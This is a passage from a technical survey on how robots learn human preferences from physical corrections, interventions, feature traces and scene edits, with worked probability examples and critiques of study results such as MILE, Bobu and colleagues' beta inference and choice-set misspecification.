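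In a test of MILE, a real arm had to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole. The arm started with a policy that could not do the task. After four rounds of training, with three supervised attempts in each, it succeeded 80% of the time, while methods without a model of the person's decision to step in struggled to improve. Ten people then supervised the same arm and took control 30–40% of the time. MILE's model predicted their takeovers better than a rule that always predicted no takeover or an ordinary neural network trained on earlier rounds. This result is better evidence for the model than the paper's simulations, where the simulated people used the model's own formula to decide when to step in.

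### Inferring the goal from the moment of contact

The timing of a takeover can also help a robot work out where the person wants it to go. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used recordings of 120 people supervising a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. Each person watched 64 placements and could push the arm at any time. The recordings contain 3,585 corrections.

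The researchers trained a neural network to predict when a person would step in, given the robot's path and a candidate goal. Its inputs described the arm's movement over time, including whether it was heading straight for the goal and how efficient its path was. The network predicted corrections better than a version given only the path's efficiency, the usual measure in Boltzmann-rational models. Removing the distance to the goal from the inputs improved the predictions, which suggests that people attend more to how the arm is moving than to how far it still has to go.

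By Bayes' rule, a goal becomes more probable if people with that goal would tend to step in at that moment. The researchers combined this with the place where the person took hold of the arm and the speed and direction of the first movement:

P(goal | moment, push) ∝ P(moment | goal, path)^w · P(push | goal)^(1−w)

They set w, the weight on timing, to 0.8. Suppose the first movement fits the red and blue holes equally well, but a takeover at this moment is three times as likely if red is the goal. The odds on red are then 3^0.8, or about 2.4 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.71.

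For corrections in the first 90% of the robot's path, combining the moment of the correction with the push located the goal better than either alone. Once the researchers included later corrections, the combination did worse than the push alone, because by then people were taking hold of the arm close to the hole. Timing also added nothing when the robot could wait to see where the person let go, because people usually let go very near the goal. In this task, then, timing helped the robot respond sooner but not learn the goal more precisely.

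### Preferences from before and after a correction

Wang's later paper turns the same kind of record into comparisons and uses them to learn a *value function*, V, which gives each state a number. It uses 876 corrections, all from the first 90% of the robot's path, which leaves enough movement to study before and after the takeover. About three-quarters of the recorded corrections were excluded because they came in the last tenth of the path or were otherwise unsuitable.

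The method can compare the corrected path after the takeover with the rest of the planned path, either by their average values or by stretching both to the same length and comparing them at 30 matching points.

For the time before the takeover, there are two hypotheses. In the first, the robot's behaviour gets steadily worse until the person has had enough:

V(x_t) > V(x_{t+1}) at every step before the takeover

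Here x_t describes the robot's movement at time t in relation to a candidate goal. In the second hypothesis, the robot seems to do well at first, so the value rises to a peak and then drops:

V(x_{t+1}) > V(x_t) before the peak, and V(x_t) > V(x_{t+1}) after it

Nobody observes the peak, so the method alternates between estimating where it was and fitting the value function. Under either hypothesis, the method can compare either neighbouring moments alone or every pair of moments whose order the hypothesis fixes.

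The likelihood of a set of comparisons is

P(comparisons | goal) = Π F((V(preferred) − V(other)) / σ)

The symbol Π denotes the product of the probabilities, F is the same function as in MILE, and σ, which Wang set to 0.1, measures how noisy the comparisons are. Suppose the values at four successive moments are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Under the hypothesis that the values fall steadily, each of the two rises has a probability of 0.16 and the fall has a probability of 0.84, so the likelihood is 0.16 × 0.16 × 0.84, or about 0.02. Under the hypothesis that they peak at the third moment, all three changes are in the expected direction, so the likelihood is 0.84³, or about 0.60.

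To infer a goal, the robot scores every point on a one-centimetre grid by the average log-likelihood of the comparisons and turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts V to concentrate these probabilities around the true goal. The method therefore needs earlier corrections whose goals are known.

Wang tested the value functions by using them to infer goals and to forecast how many seconds remained before the person stepped in. The goal error below is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the inferred probabilities are from a target centred on the true goal, with zero being a perfect match. A linear value function is a weighted sum of features, and a nonlinear one is a small neural network.

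| Comparisons used | Goal error, linear | Goal error, nonlinear | Forecast error, nonlinear (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After: average of each path | 1.704 | 0.703 | 1.12 |
| After: 30 matching points | 1.574 | 0.073 | 1.18 |
| Before: steadily falling, neighbouring moments | 2.095 | 0.159 | 0.94 |
| Before: steadily falling, all pairs | 2.043 | 0.216 | 1.14 |
| Before: peak then drop, neighbouring moments | 2.570 | 0.239 | 1.11 |
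| Before: peak then drop, all pairs | 2.884 | 0.500 | 1.20 |

The matching points were best for finding the goal. The steadily falling hypothesis was best for forecasting, and it beat the more complex peak-then-drop hypothesis on both tasks. Linear value functions did far worse at finding the goal, so a weighted sum of these features described poorly what people were reacting to.

These figures come from the tests Wang used to choose settings. In the final comparison, a model with separate value functions for before and after the takeover had the lowest goal error, though it was not significantly better than the matching points or the steadily falling hypothesis alone. Its forecasts were also close to the best. Both results held up for people whose corrections were not in the training data. For such people, an adaptation of MILE became significantly worse at finding goals, and the matching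 points became significantly worse at forecasting. Shuffling the order of the values before a takeover worsened the forecasts of five of the six models, so how the values changed over time mattered as well as their size.

An error of one second makes the forecasts look more useful to a working robot than they are. The model was given the true goal, and every test case ended in a correction, so it had to predict only when the person would step in, not whether they would. Everyone was also trying to match the same colours, so success with new people shows that they react to a robot's mistakes in similar ways, but not that the method could find a preference that only one of them holds.

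### Waiting for the robot to recover

Expert intervention learning and MILE both tie a takeover to what the robot is doing at that moment. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, found a different pattern when eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. Compared with the best available action, the robot's action was about as good when people stepped in as when they did not. What set the takeovers apart was that the robot had stopped making progress over the preceding steps, or had lost ground. The researchers' model therefore gives a high probability of stepping in when

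V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) < δ

and a low one otherwise. V is now the value of a state for completing the task, k is how many steps the person looks back, and δ is the least progress they will accept. When the researchers used this model to simulate people, six learning algorithms came out in the same order as with real users. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that MILE considers only the current state and misses people who wait to see whether the robot will fail.

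The corrections were often worse than what a well-trained robot would have done, and sometimes followed a different strategy, such as grasping an object from the other side. Someone who takes over from a stuck arm may only want to get it moving. If the robot treats the new path as a preference, it may wrongly infer that the person prefers grasping from that side.

People may also intervene only after an error has grown. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, attribute such delays to distraction, small errors that become visible only as they add up, and trust that the robot will recover. People in their tests also delayed, and sometimes took over too late to prevent a crash. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices relied on clear signs such as the robot stopping, and one participant deliberately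 gave the robot time to resolve a problem.

A robot can learn the wrong thing from a late takeover. In Zhu and colleagues' example, a robot drifts off its path and the person takes control just before it hits a tree, so the robot learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the path. With the fixed window used in expert intervention learning, the robot may even treat the start of the drift as good enough.

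Zhu and colleagues instead ask the person afterwards roughly how much error they had been tolerating. They assume that the person steps in when the total cost of the recent steps exceeds a tolerance. If one stretch of driving led to a takeover at tolerance A, and another did not at a tolerance B no higher than A, then

cost of the first > A ≥ B ≥ cost of the second

The robot can learn a cost function from such comparisons without knowing exactly when the error began. In simulated driving and walking tasks, this approach led to fewer crashes than methods that ignored the delay. It relies on people judging their own tolerance in hindsight, and they are often poor at quantifying such things.

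### How the robot's competence changes corrections

A person's tolerance also depends on how well the robot has been doing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, studied 60 people in the shape-placing task. Without help, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of its placements for half of them and 25% for the other half. Its movements were *predictable* (short and efficient), *legible* (exaggerated to reveal the goal early) or illegible (heading first for the wrong holes). Participants believed that they would earn more if the robot succeeded and that it was learning from them, though it actually followed a fixed plan.

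The researchers expected people to trust the competent robot and correct it later. Instead, they corrected it earlier when its movements were predictable or legible:

| Movement | Robot | Average time before correction (seconds) | Share of the path still to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Competent | 13.5 | 14% |
| Predictable | Incompetent | 14.3 | 5% |
| Legible | Competent | 13.6 | 16% |
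| Legible | Incompetent | 14.8 | 4% |

People also corrected about 10% of the placements that the competent robot would have got right, compared with 2% for the incompetent one, so distrust of a poor robot does not explain the unnecessary corrections. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. If so, an early push is partly a response to the robot's record, and a robot that treats it only as a sign of a strong preference will overestimate how much the person cares.

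Legible movement did not significantly improve people's judgement of when a correction was necessary. How hard people pushed was also not a good guide to the quality of their corrections. Harder pushes were slightly more precise overall, but the correlation was at most 0.18, and only 0.01 for the incompetent robot with legible movements.

The timing results are less certain than their very small p-values suggest. The analysis treated almost 2,000 corrections as independent, but each person made many of them, and each combination of competence and movement had only ten people.

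### What silence can mean

The same experiment directly tests how reliably silence indicates a successful placement, because the researchers knew which placements would have failed. Wang and colleagues report that people missed 11.3% of the incompetent robot's failures and 2.8% of the competent robot's. They also report that failures made up 4.1% of the uncorrected placements for the incompetent robot and 7.1% for the competent one.

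These figures do not fit the design. The incompetent robot was due to fail 48 times in 64 placements. If a person missed 11.3% of those failures, that is about five, alongside about 16 successes that they rightly left alone. Failures would then make up about a quarter of the uncorrected placements, not 4.1%. The numbers for both robots fit closely if the paper has swapped the two measures:

| | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
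|---|---|---|
| Failures that people missed | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Failures among uncorrected placements | 11.3% | 2.8% |

On this reading, people were more likely to miss a failure by the competent robot, as the researchers had originally expected. Silence was still better evidence of success for that robot because it failed less often. The paper's advice to rely less on silence when the robot is highly competent would then be wrong for this task. Interpreting silence therefore requires estimates of both the robot's failure rate and how often people miss its failures.

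Even an attentive person may refrain from intervening for reasons unrelated to approval. Under the operating procedure in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), the supervisor does not intervene once the robot has gone badly off course, so that the robot can explore until time runs out. A learner that treated the lack of intervention as approval would wrongly infer that the robot was behaving well.

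The absence of a correction is most informative when the person is watching, can step in easily and has no reason to wait. Even then, it shows only that the behaviour was not bad enough to be worth correcting. An owner who does not correct the mug's height may still prefer it ten centimetres lower, and the robot should keep that possibility open until it has evidence from a push, a comparison or a question.

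## Preferences the robot's model cannot express

The methods described so far can only change the weights on features the robot already has. Suppose the coffee arm has features for how close the mug is to the table and how upright the mug is, but none for the open laptop in its path. The owner pushes the arm sideways to keep the mug away from the keyboard, and the mug drops a little as it moves. If closeness to the table rises by 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.5, the all-at-once update raises the weight on closeness by 0.05. The arm then carries the mug lower, still over the laptop, and the owner has to push again.

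This is *misspecification*, which means that the model cannot represent the true preference. The remedies for unintended corrections don't solve it. The one-at-a-time rule picks the largest change among the features in the model, so it would also attribute the push to the table. The Kalman filter's uncertainty about the table would shrink with every push. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that even methods that track uncertainty estimate only which hypothesis is correct, not whether any of them is.

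If a robot's model lacks a feature that the user cares about, more evidence can make the robot behave worse. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated 500 people who each cared about three features to different degrees. Each person gave a robot one demonstration and then answered ten comparisons, and the robot used an existing Bayesian method to learn how much each feature mattered to them. The robot learned well when its model included all three features. When one was missing, its behaviour got worse as people answered more questions, because it interpreted every answer as being about the two features it had.

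### Inferring β together with θ

The rationality parameter β usually stands for how carefully people choose, and the designer fixes it in advance. Bobu and colleagues instead treat it as a second unknown, a measure of how well the robot's features can explain what the person did. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extend the idea from pushes to demonstrations. The robot updates its beliefs about both unknowns at once:

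P(θ, β | u_h) ∝ P(u_h | θ, β) · P(θ, β)

If some θ makes the push u_h look like a good choice, a high β fits the evidence. If the push looks like a poor choice under every θ, a β near zero fits better, because it treats all pushes as almost equally likely. At β = 0, the probability of the push doesn't depend on θ, so the push doesn't change the robot's beliefs about θ.

In a small example, the owner can push the mug down, twist it or push it sideways. Under the first hypothesis, the owner wants the mug low, so pushing down costs 0 and the other two pushes cost 1. Under the second, the owner wants the mug upright, so twisting costs 0 and the others cost 1. β is either 0 or 3, and the four combinations of hypothesis and β start out equally probable. The chance of each push is then:

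| Hypothesis | β | Down | Twist | Sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants it low | 3 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Wants it upright | 3 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Either | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

If the owner pushes sideways, the probability that β = 0 rises from 0.5 to 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.045), or 0.88, and the two hypotheses about what the owner wants remain equally likely. If the owner pushes down, the probability that β = 3 rises to 0.59 and the probability that the owner wants the mug low rises to 0.77.

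A robot with β fixed at 3 would also stay undecided after this sideways push, which is equally costly under both hypotheses. But it becomes overconfident when a push fits one hypothesis slightly better. Suppose the sideways push also lowers the mug, so that its cost is only 0.5 if the owner wants the mug low. The robot with fixed β then raises the probability of that hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.79, while the robot that infers β raises it only to 0.57. However, the robot that infers β also learns less from a plain downward push, reaching 0.77 where the robot with fixed β would reach 0.95.

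The method works only if every θ has the same length. The formula uses only the product of β and θ, so θ = (2, 0) with β = 1 predicts the same pushes as θ = (1, 0) with β = 2. If θ could have any length, a low β might mean either that the hypothesis explained the push badly or that θ was long. Bobu and colleagues therefore give every θ a length of one. The direction of θ then describes what the person cares about, and β describes how well that explains the push.

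When β is low under every hypothesis, what the robot should do depends on its job. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with someone could stop and ask, while one that is only corrected occasionally could ignore the push and carry on. It could also plan with its updated beliefs, which will have barely changed.

### Estimating β from a single push

Tracking a probability for every combination of θ and β takes too long while someone is pushing. The robot therefore uses a shortcut, which is to ask how efficient the push was. Let u* be the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. The estimate is

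β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u_h‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push, which is seven for an arm with seven joints, and λ is the weight on the person's effort.

Suppose λ = 1 and the owner's push has a squared size of 25. If the push goes almost straight down, the smallest push that lowers the mug as far might have a squared size of 24, so β̂ = 7/2 = 3.5. If it goes mostly sideways, a push with a squared size of 1 might have lowered the mug just as far, so β̂ = 7/48, or about 0.15. Someone who wanted the mug lower probably wouldn't have pushed so hard sideways.

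The robot then converts β̂ into a probability that its features can explain the push, using earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. The update becomes

θ̂ ← θ̂ + αw(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

Here w is that probability after also accounting for how the features changed. When w = 1 this is the all-at-once update, and when w = 0 the robot learns nothing. With w = 0.1, the sideways push over the laptop would raise the weight on closeness by 0.005 instead of 0.05. People often change several features by accident, so Bobu and colleagues estimate β̂ separately for each feature.

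### Tests with people

To collect the earlier pushes, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct a robot arm carrying a cup. Each was told to change the cup's height, its angle or its distance from their body. The researchers then calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot had known about only some of these features. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). Pushes about unknown features still changed the known features noticeably, so an ordinary learner would have drawn false conclusions.

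Another 12 people, aged 18 to 30, corrected an arm that learned as they pushed. Ten had technical backgrounds, and none had used this robot before. The arm either carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. For each error, the researchers ran one task in which the robot's model included the relevant feature and one in which it did not. Everyone used both a fixed and an estimated β, without knowing how either worked.

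| Measure | Robot had the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the desired path's features | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) |
| How far the weights wandered during learning | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Less with estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

In the survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This is unsurprising, since a robot that ignores a push that does not fit its model still does not do what the person asked.

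The results are good evidence that the method prevents false learning in tasks like these, but weaker evidence that it has no drawback when the robot has the right feature, because a study of 12 people can easily miss a modest slowdown like the one in the worked example. The researchers also fitted the link between β̂ and missing features on the same kinds of correction they later tested. They acknowledge that without such data the method depends heavily on settings that nobody can yet choose automatically.

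### When the problem stays hidden

The robot can detect a missing feature only if the person's behaviour looks odd in terms of the features it has. Bobu and colleagues show how this can fail. They asked 12 people to guide an arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model included movement efficiency and the distances to the table and a laptop, but not the distance to the person. When people kept the cup away from their bodies, β was correctly low under every hypothesis. But from a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. From one of these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop.

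The opposite error occurred when people were asked to keep the cup close to the table. Most lowered it gradually, but the robot's measure adds up the distance to the table at every point, so the best motion by that measure was to lower the cup to table height immediately and keep it there. The robot had the right feature, but a single demonstration looked too poor to identify it clearly, so the robot needed all 12 together.

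A low β can therefore mean a missing feature, an imprecise person or a wrong assumption about how people choose, and the method cannot distinguish between these. A missing feature can also look like slight noise in the person's behaviour. More varied evidence helps, because a wrong hypothesis that explains one demonstration is less likely to explain many. People's systematic errors are a separate source of failure, with their own remedies.

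A more flexible model does not remove the difficulty. A neural network that can represent almost any reward function can usually fit a single push, so β stays high even if the fitted reward function is wrong. Bobu and colleagues consider this a fundamental problem. A small, rigid model is more likely to lack the right feature, but the omission is easier to detect.

### Teaching the missing feature

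In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) propose that the person teach the robot a missing feature directly instead of demonstrating the whole task. If β̂ falls below a threshold, suggesting that a feature is missing, the robot asks for several *feature traces*. For each trace, the person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, without letting the feature increase along the way. To teach the laptop feature, the owner holds the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance seems comfortable, then repeats this from other heights and in other directions.

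The owner never has to put a number on any position. The robot learns a function φ(s), represented by a small neural network, from the order of the states along each trace. It uses the same formula as for comparisons, applied to states:

P(s above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Training then minimises the loss

L = −Σ ln P(s above s′) − c Σ [ln P(s above s′) + ln P(s′ above s)]

The first sum runs over all pairs of states in the same trace, with s coming before s′, and it gets smaller as the earlier state's score rises relative to the later one's. Alone, it would allow one trace to run from 9 down to 6 and another from 3 down to 0, even though both started directly above the laptop. The second sum prevents this by comparing pairs of starting points and pairs of end points, and it is smallest when the two states in each pair have the same score. A pair with equal scores adds 1.39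 to this sum, and a pair whose scores differ by 1 adds 1.63. The constant c sets the weight of the second sum.

A few traces provide many comparisons. A trace of 30 states contains 435 ordered pairs, so ten traces give 4,350, plus 90 pairs of starts and ends. If a trace can't begin where the feature is strongest, the person can roughly rate the feature's strength at the start from 0 to 10.

The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then updates that weight using the push it could not explain. If that push reduced the total for the laptop feature from 0.7 to 0.3, a learning rate of 0.5 gives the feature a weight of −0.2. The robot uses the one-at-a-time rule here, so the weight on closeness to the table does not change.

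### How well feature traces work

Bobu and colleagues first tested the method with traces from someone who knew how it worked. They taught a seven-jointed arm six features and checked each at 10,000 positions, many of them far from the traces. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), a longer account of the work, reports that four traces were enough to learn the height above the table and the distance from a laptop well. A feature that penalised passing between two objects needed more traces, and the network still learned only its general shape.

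The main difficulty was the number of inputs. The network received the positions of the objects and all the robot's joints, along with the orientation of the robot's hand. Many of these change together, so the network often relied on the wrong ones. The researchers therefore trained it on either positions or orientation alone, depending on the feature. An automatic rule for choosing between the two was right about 85% of the time, so the robot might have to ask the person which one matters.

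They then compared the method with deep IRL, which learns a neural-network reward from demonstrations and has to discover the features itself. The robot's model had two features, one of them irrelevant, and lacked a third that mattered. Feature traces gave a reward closer to the true one whatever the amount of data. Ten traces also led to better paths than deep IRL produced from ten demonstrations, even though the demonstrations contained more recorded states. One reason may be that demonstrations mostly show good states, while a trace also shows bad ones. For example, demonstrations of people going around a laptop don't show how bad it is to be directly above it.

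Twelve people with technical backgrounds, 11 of them men, also taught features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, because the pandemic had ruled out using the real one. After some practice, each gave ten traces for each of three features. Their features were much closer to the expert's than to random ones, and the difference from the expert's was not statistically significant (p = 0.0964). When the researchers combined these features with an expert's pushes, the robot still learned a more accurate reward than deep IRL did from expert demonstrations on the real arm. Bobu and colleagues later had people teach all the features from scratch, and the advantage was less clear when the features came from novices.

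These participants had an easier job than a real owner because the researchers told them which feature to teach and showed them what the practice feature looked like. An owner who has just pushed the arm away from a laptop probably knows why, but may not know how to demonstrate the reason. Bobu and colleagues suggest that some features, such as comfort, might be too abstract to teach by moving the arm. Hard limits, such as never crossing a line, could also be awkward to show gradually.

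### Learning the whole reward from scratch

Mehta and Losey use a neural network instead of a list of features to assign a reward to each state of the robot and its surroundings. They train the network on demonstrations, corrections and comparisons to rate the person's input above the alternatives.

A comparison already comes with an alternative. For demonstrations and corrections, the robot creates alternatives by adding smooth random bends to the path the person showed. If ξ_c is the corrected part of a path, ξ_r the part it replaced and ξ̃_c a randomly bent version of the correction, the loss for a correction is

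L = −ln P(ξ_c better than ξ_r) − average of ln P(ξ_c better than ξ̃_c)

The probabilities come from the usual two-option formula. The first term assumes only that the correction was an improvement, as in coactive learning. The second makes the stronger assumption that the correction was better than anything close to it. If the owner moves the mug ten centimetres away from the laptop but would have preferred twenty, the robot wrongly learns from the second term that ten is better than twelve.

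The robot trains three such networks from different random starting points and averages their rewards. Disagreement between the networks indicates uncertainty, and the robot can show the person two paths chosen so that the answer will resolve as much of the disagreement as possible. In the simulation with 500 people, the robot learned more from questions chosen this way than from random ones.

Mehta and Losey tested the method with 15 people and a real robot arm. Five people taught the arm to carry a cup close to the table, five taught it to keep away from the user, and five taught it to scoop with a cup and pour. Each person gave only six inputs, two of each type, and also taught the same task using three other methods that also had no features. The new method did better than all three at keeping away from the user. In the other two tasks it did better than two of them, but not the simplest,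 which just imitates the person's demonstrations. Participants thought the new method learned their task better than the others did.

A further simulation compared it with coactive learning, which relies on known features, and with feature traces. Each task involved reaching a goal and respecting one other preference. After 20 demonstrations and corrections, the method from scratch compared as follows:

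| Features the robot knew | Stay close to the table | Avoid the laptop | Keep the cup upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | No significant difference | Worse than traces, similar to coactive | Worse than both |
| Only the distance to the goal | Better than traces, similar to coactive | Better than both | Better than both |
| Neither | Better than both | Better than both | Better than both |

The first row is expected, since a robot that already has the right features has much less to learn. The other two are harder to reconcile with the earlier finding that feature traces work better than learning from scratch, especially as Mehta and Losey gave the trace method ten extra traces for every missing feature. But the two studies compared traces with different methods. Bobu and colleagues used a network that learned only from demonstrations, while Mehta and Losey's network also learned from repeated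 corrections of its own mistakes. Each group also ran the competing method itself, and Mehta and Losey did so with simulated people, so it is still unclear which works better for a real owner.

A robot that learns from scratch also loses the warning that a low β provides. The network will find some reward that fits the corrections, and the owner will learn whether it is the right one by watching the arm. Mehta and Losey note that they cannot guarantee safe behaviour unless the designer adds limits on, for example, the arm's speed or where it may go.

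### Moving the objects instead of the robot

Moving the robot's arm cannot show which of two neighbouring objects matters to the person, such as a laptop or the cup beside it. Ngui and colleagues' method, FERRET, lets the person change the scene instead. The robot repeats the same movement while the person slides the laptop away from the robot's path, until the path is acceptable. Because only the laptop has moved, its position must be the reason the person now accepts the path.

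Each edit is a feature trace, with the laptop moving instead of the arm, and the robot learns from it in nearly the same way. The original network for feature traces could not learn the feature properly from such edits, because its inputs said too little about the scene. Ngui and colleagues therefore tried other designs. In their relational model, a network gives each object a score g based on its type, its position relative to the robot's hand and properties such as whether it is open or fragile. The model then combines the scores of all the objects:

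combined score = τ ln Σ exp(g / τ), summing over the objects

With τ = 0.5, the value they used, a laptop scoring 2 and a cup scoring 0 give a combined score of 2.01, which a further step rescales to lie between 0 and 1. The highest-scoring object therefore largely determines the result, and harmless objects add little. Because the model uses relative positions, moving the laptop to the left has the same effect as moving the hand to the right.

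When a laptop and a cup were side by side, the relational model learned from the edits to avoid only the laptop. Two versions of a graph network, which learns the relations between objects on its own, also learned from the edits but avoided too wide an area. The graph networks did better in a test where the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. They learned almost perfectly that the person had no preference when the cup was closed. That test used arm movements and extra traces showing this lack of preference.

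Ngui and colleagues generated all the traces themselves. A planned user study will look at how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene. The edits in these tests were made only to teach the robot. At home, an owner may move a laptop to use it, and a robot that treated this as a correction would learn something false about where the mug may go.

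## Errors that come from a wrong model of the person

A robot can have every feature it needs and still learn the wrong preference, because it must also assume how people act on their preferences, and that assumption can be wrong. One example is the owner who moves a laptop in order to use it. Other people overlook an option, think only a few steps ahead or hold false beliefs about the robot, and a robot that does not allow for this will treat their mistakes as preferences.

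### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

A person's behaviour doesn't determine their reward function, even if they never make a mistake. Many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, a problem Ng and Russell call *degeneracy* in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that one of these functions is always zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour equally good. To address the problem, Ng and Russell chose a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

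Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, does not change which path is best. Some of it disappears once the robot has watched the person in enough different surroundings. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe another kind, which arises when the person may act irrationally and which more observation cannot remove. They call the rule that turns a person's reward function R into behaviour π a *planner*, p. The robot knows only the behaviour and has to find a planner and a reward function that satisfy

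p(R) = π

A planner that produces π whatever the person wants satisfies this equation for every reward function. The person's behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function, even if the robot knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

Suppose the owner of the coffee arm pushes the mug down whenever the arm carries it high. Each row of the table explains every push:

| What the owner wants | How the owner chooses |
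|---|---|
| The mug low | Does what is best |
| The mug high | Does what is worst |
| Nothing in particular | Pushes down regardless |
| To make exactly these pushes | Does whatever is most rewarding at that moment |

The robot will carry the mug low if it accepts the first explanation and high if it accepts the second. The owner's future pushes will be consistent with both explanations.

The Boltzmann-rational model contains the same ambiguity. Its predictions depend only on the product of β and R, and (−β) · (−R) gives the same product. Someone with the opposite preferences who tended to pick the options they liked less would therefore make the same choices with the same probabilities. Designers sensibly exclude this person by requiring β to be positive, but they could not have learned the sign of β from the choices.

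### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the common scientific practice of choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits the data does not pick out the right pair of planner and reward function. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any pair that fits can generate the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The pairs in the last two rows of the table need only a few lines of code beyond a description of the behaviour, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.

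An explanation of someone's behaviour that people would find reasonable has to be detailed, because it must include the size of each of the person's biases. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person.

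This part of the argument is a conjecture, and "simple" depends on the programming language. The second row of the table shows a harder problem. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes hardly any extra code, so even if the true explanation were the simplest, its opposite would be nearly as simple.

One objection is that the argument proves too much, since it would also stop physicists from separating the laws of nature from the universe's initial conditions. A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, considers two physical theories that make identical predictions. No data can distinguish them, so anyone who only wants predictions can use either. A robot cannot choose between reward functions as freely, because its choice determines whether it moves the mug up or down.

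People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and think a few might be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data.

A third reply is to look at how a person decides. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if he has four tens. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which fits two preferences that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that he will win. Someone who could read the steps of her reasoning could tell which preference she has, but only if they knew what each step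 referred to, and nobody can yet work that out for a human brain. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would also help, but only on the assumption that she then tries to get what she wants.

The methods for learning from pushes already rely on normative assumptions, such as that a push usually improves the path. The result shows that a designer has to choose these assumptions, so it matters how much harm a slightly wrong choice does. It does not show that the assumptions are wrong.

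### Options the person never had

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. A cheaper pack with more peanuts is on the shelf, but its packaging is dull and the shopper never notices it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

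This error can grow quickly with repeated observations. In the rug example, one detour raised the odds that the rug matters to about 3.28 to 1, but a detour forced by a sofa should leave them at 1 to 1. If the robot does not know about the sofa and sees the person go around on five days running, it multiplies the odds by the same factor each time and reaches about 377 to 1, a probability of 0.997. Each further detour makes the robot more certain, even though none of them is evidence that the rug matters.

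A more careful robot could treat the blocked route as a possibility. If it gives even odds that the way over the rug was closed all week, the probability of five detours is

½ · 0.88⁵ + ½ ≈ 0.77 if the rug matters, and ½ · 0.27⁵ + ½ ≈ 0.50 if it does not

The probability that the rug matters is then only about 0.60. Further detours would bring it back towards 0.5, because a closed route becomes the more likely explanation for all of them. To learn more, the system would have to find out whether the route was open, by looking or asking.

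Freedman and colleagues classify such errors by how the robot's choice set differs from the person's and by whether the person could have chosen the best option across both sets. They simulated demonstrations in four grids with lava and a goal, using 24 pairs of choice sets for each class of error. The table shows the average reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. A negative number means the error helped.

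| | Robot leaves out some real options | Robot adds options the person lacked | Robot does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person could choose the best option | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.001 |
| Person could not choose the best option | Cannot happen | 0.228 | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every class, so most errors did not change what the robot did. The large average in the bottom right comes from a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7.

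The first two numbers in the top row cancel exactly, which follows from a theorem. Let G(C) be the reward the robot earns if it interprets the person's choice using the choice set C. If the real set is X and the robot assumes Y, the loss is G(X) − G(Y). If the sets are swapped and the person would still make the same choice, the loss is G(Y) − G(X). The expected loss is therefore zero if the two errors are equally likely.

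The requirement of equal likelihood is the doubtful one, because designers tend to list every option that is physically possible, while people overlook some options, cannot reach others or never think of them. A robot will therefore assume too many options more often than too few. Freedman and colleagues recommend assuming too many anyway, because it makes the worst case less likely.

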